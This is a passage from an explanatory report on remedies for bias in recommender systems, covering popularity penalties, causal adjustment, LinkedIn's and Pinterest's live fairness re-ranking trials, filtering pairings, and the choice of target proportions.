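The large gains in the middle column are partly due to the test itself, since any model that recommends fewer popular items scores higher on a test that contains few of them. The gains of 2% on Yahoo and 6% on Coat are smaller but better evidence, because the old model's choices didn't determine what people saw. On the ordinary test, accuracy rose on every dataset except Globo, where three of the five rival methods did better than the penalty.

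Increasing β steadily reduced both the leading layer's share of the total and the share of popular items in the recommendations. Accuracy rose at first, then fell. Lin and colleagues say it fell because popularity is partly a sign of quality, so removing all of its influence discards useful information.

These experiments support a theory better than re-ranking can, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the effect changed with it. They support the claim that the leading layer carries popularity into the recommendations, but they are weaker evidence about why that layer became too strong. A penalty on scores that follow popularity would reduce the share of hits whether small embeddings or something else had inflated those scores. The experiments also measured items rather than groups of people, and a model that recommends fewer hits could still recommend too many action films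 to women.

### The causal adjustment in use

Wang and colleagues proposed an adjustment that averages the prediction over all the mixes of genres found among users. Doing this exactly would mean running the model once for every mix, so they calculate the average mix and run the model once with that. This shortcut is exact only for linear models. Their models are not linear, but they argue that the error is small.

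Tests of the adjustment used two models on MovieLens 1M and Amazon book ratings. Recall in the top 20 rose by 6% to 9% in all four combinations of model and dataset. Among the users whose tastes had changed most, it rose by 12% to 23%. On MovieLens, the adjustment also matched recommended genres to users' histories more closely than calibrated re-ranking did, and re-ranking reduced recall.

That comparison put re-ranking at a disadvantage, because Wang and colleagues tried calibration weights only up to 0.5 and kept the one with the best recall, whereas Steck used 0.99 by default. Wang and colleagues showed that their method can reduce skew without losing accuracy, but not that it reduces skew more than re-ranking can.

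The larger gains for people with changing tastes fit the theory, because a user's past mix of genres is most misleading when their tastes have changed. But the gains could have a simpler explanation, which is that the adjusted model relies less on a user's own history and more on the average user. That should help whenever a history is out of date, whether or not there is a confounder. The finished method also blends the adjusted scores with those of an ordinary model, and combining two models often improves accuracy by itself. When Wang and colleagues removed the blending, the adjusted model still outperformed the ordinary one, so blending isn't the whole explanation. A further control would add the same extra component to the model but feed it each user's own mix of genres. If accuracy rose just as much, the averaging would not be the reason for the gains.

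### Representative searches at LinkedIn

Live trials can show what drawbacks remedies have in use. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes a live trial in LinkedIn Recruiter, which employers use to search for candidates. The target for each search was the mix of men and women among all members who met the recruiter's criteria. If 40% of those members were women, the top five results had to include at least two women, and the top ten at least four.

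The method fills the list from the top. If a gender is about to fall below its minimum, the next place goes to that gender's highest-scoring remaining candidate. Otherwise it goes to the highest-scoring candidate whose gender hasn't reached its maximum. Geyik and colleagues prove that this always meets the minimums for up to three groups, but it can fail with four or more, such as when a company combines gender with age.

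For three weeks in 2018, LinkedIn gave the re-ranked results to a random half of its Recruiter users, who numbered in the hundreds of thousands.

| | Original ranking | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Searches with representative results | 33% | 95% |
| Share of the top 100 held by the less favoured gender, relative to its target | About 77% | About 99% |

The number of messages recruiters sent and the number candidates answered positively changed by no more than 1%, which could be due to chance. LinkedIn then introduced the re-ranking for all Recruiter users.

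The first row overstates the bias of the original ranking. A search counted as representative only if it met the minimum for each gender at every place in the list. If half of the candidates are women, each successive pair of places must contain one woman and one man, and a random order of ten places would meet this condition only once in 32 times on average. The second row better reflects the size of the shortfall, although chance contributes to that too.

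Both rows measure what the method was designed to enforce. The message totals are independent evidence that re-ranking didn't make the product less useful to recruiters. They don't show whether women received more messages or more jobs, because the published results don't break down messages by gender or include hires.

Geyik and colleagues chose re-ranking over retraining mainly because re-ranking works with any model and can be applied after other rules that change the list, such as one that removes people who already work for the recruiter's company.

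### Skin tones on Pinterest

*Representation Online Matters* (Silva, Juneja and colleagues, 2023) reports a longer series of A/B tests at Pinterest, where people search pictures for ideas. Searches for fashion and beauty often returned pictures of people with a narrow range of skin tones. The company used software to estimate the skin tone in each picture, without guessing anything about the user. The main measure was the share of searches in which the top ten relevant pictures included every range of skin tones.

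The first method took the best remaining picture from each range in turn. In a five-week test in October 2020, it raised the measure by 250% in search, and engagement also rose. In a ten-week test on related products, it raised the measure by 270%, with no clear change in engagement. Pinterest published only relative changes, so a 250% rise could mean an increase from 4% of searches to 14%, or from 20% to 70%.

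Taking turns ignores how much better one picture may be than another. Pinterest therefore moved to a determinantal point process, which values a set of pictures by:

$$2\theta \sum_i u_i + \log \det S$$

Here $u_i$ is the predicted usefulness of picture *i*, *S* is a table of how similar the pictures are to each other, and θ sets the weight on usefulness. For two pictures with similarity *s*, the determinant is 1 − *s*². Suppose the first picture is already in place, and two candidates for second place have similarities to it of 0.9 and 0.1. If θ is 2, the more similar candidate is chosen only if its predicted usefulness is at least 0.41 higher.

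When Pinterest compared the two methods on related products in 2022, the new method gave slightly less variety, but clicks and saves rose by more than 5% and the share of users who bought something rose by 1.3%. Changing the retrieval stage as well made the candidates 8% more varied by the same measure, but the final lists were only about 1% more varied because the ranking stage made little use of the extra choice.

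Neither company lost engagement, whereas Steck's heaviest weights on calibration halved recall. The results probably differ because the re-ranking changed different things. Someone looking for a shirt can be equally happy with a picture of a darker- or lighter-skinned model, but someone who wants an action film may not want a romance. Other remedies used on live platforms have been costly. For example, Meta's system for balancing advert delivery raised the price of reaching each person.

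The trials also didn't test for amplification, because neither LinkedIn nor Pinterest compared its lists with the clicks or messages its model had learned from. LinkedIn compared its lists with the pool of candidates, and Pinterest checked whether every skin tone appeared.

### Blocking, removing and switching off

When a model recommends two items together and the pairing is offensive, the company needs a faster fix than retraining. It can immediately block the two items from appearing together. But if it blocks a horror film from appearing beside a documentary about a religious minority, a similar film added the next week can take its place.

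A broader rule would keep all horror films away from all films about that religion. It would cover the new film, but it would also separate a horror film based on Jewish folklore from a documentary about the same folklore, even though viewers of one might want to see the other.

Even an accurate filter can block more harmless pairings than insulting ones if insulting ones are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 pairings that involve films about gay life are insulting. A filter that catches 90% of these and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest would block 90 insulting pairings and 495 harmless ones. Films about gay life would lose almost 6% of their links to other films, while films that the filter never checks would lose none. A filter meant to protect a group would then make films about that group harder to find. Blocking a link only in its worse direction, or sending uncertain cases to reviewers, would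 reduce the loss.

Removing labels is less effective than it seems. When Wang and colleagues removed genre labels from each model, skew fell less than it did with calibrated re-ranking, probably because the models could still infer much of the same information from viewing histories. Recall in the top 20 changed by no more than about 2% in either direction, though recall in the top 10 fell by 7% in one of the four cases. Removing a label from a model's output, as Google did with "gorilla", doesn't correct the underlying mistake. Adding an instruction to be fair is similarly crude, and in language models it often widened the gap between genders.

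Switching off the whole feature, as Walmart and Facebook did, is the only one of these controls that also stops insulting recommendations nobody has noticed yet. It also removes every useful recommendation, so it makes sense as a first response while engineers look for the cause. None of these controls is designed to correct amplification. For example, blocking a handful of pairings would leave a list that is 85% action unchanged.

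### Which mix is the right one?

Researchers disagree about which proportions a corrected list should match, and that choice can matter more than the algorithm. On a job site, for example, women might make up half of all members and 30% of the members who meet a recruiter's criteria, but have received 20% of recruiters' past messages for similar jobs.

| Target | Women's share of the list |
|---|---|
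| Match past behaviour | 20% |
| Match the qualified candidates | 30% |
| Match all members | 50% |
| Serve each group equally well | No fixed share |

Tsintzou and colleagues use swaps to reach the first target. Under that target, a list with 20% women has no bias disparity and needs no correction, even if recruiters had been overlooking women for years. LinkedIn chose the second target, which Geyik and colleagues relate to equal opportunity because a qualified woman should be as likely to appear as a qualified man. The third target ignores qualifications, but the second isn't neutral either, since recruiters write the criteria. A requirement of ten years without a career break, for example, would exclude more women than men before the target was calculated.

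Matching the past is more defensible for films, but it has problems there too. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach point out that old preferences may no longer apply, and that calibration can make a list less varied for someone with a narrow history. Steck warns that it can keep people inside their existing interests, and suggests mixing the user's past with a broader distribution:

$$\text{target} = \beta \times \text{broad mix} + (1-\beta) \times \text{past mix}$$

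If a user's history is 70% romance, the broad mix is 50% romance and β is 0.2, the target becomes 66% romance. Someone still has to choose β and the broad mix. In one method in the survey, experts set a target for the whole service, which is then combined with each user's own target.

Another target is to serve groups equally well, which is measured by comparing how often each group gets, or appears in, recommendations that turn out to be good. Google's penalty for uneven accuracy was designed for this. It is the hardest target to measure, because a company has to know what people would have liked, but it exposes a fault that the other targets don't. For example, a recruiter's list could contain exactly 30% women and still leave out the women best suited to the job.

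The lack of agreement also makes it hard to say which remedy is best. Nehzati (2026), in *A Reproducibility Study on Recommender Systems and Fairness Aware Models*, notes that researchers' results are difficult to compare because they use different datasets, models and definitions of fairness. Among the 53 papers that Corrêa da Silva and Jannach surveyed, direct comparisons of existing methods were the rarest kind. Even a direct comparison would need an agreed target. On the job site, a method that moved women's share from 25% to 30% would succeed by LinkedIn's standard but make the bias worse by Tsintzou and colleagues' standard.
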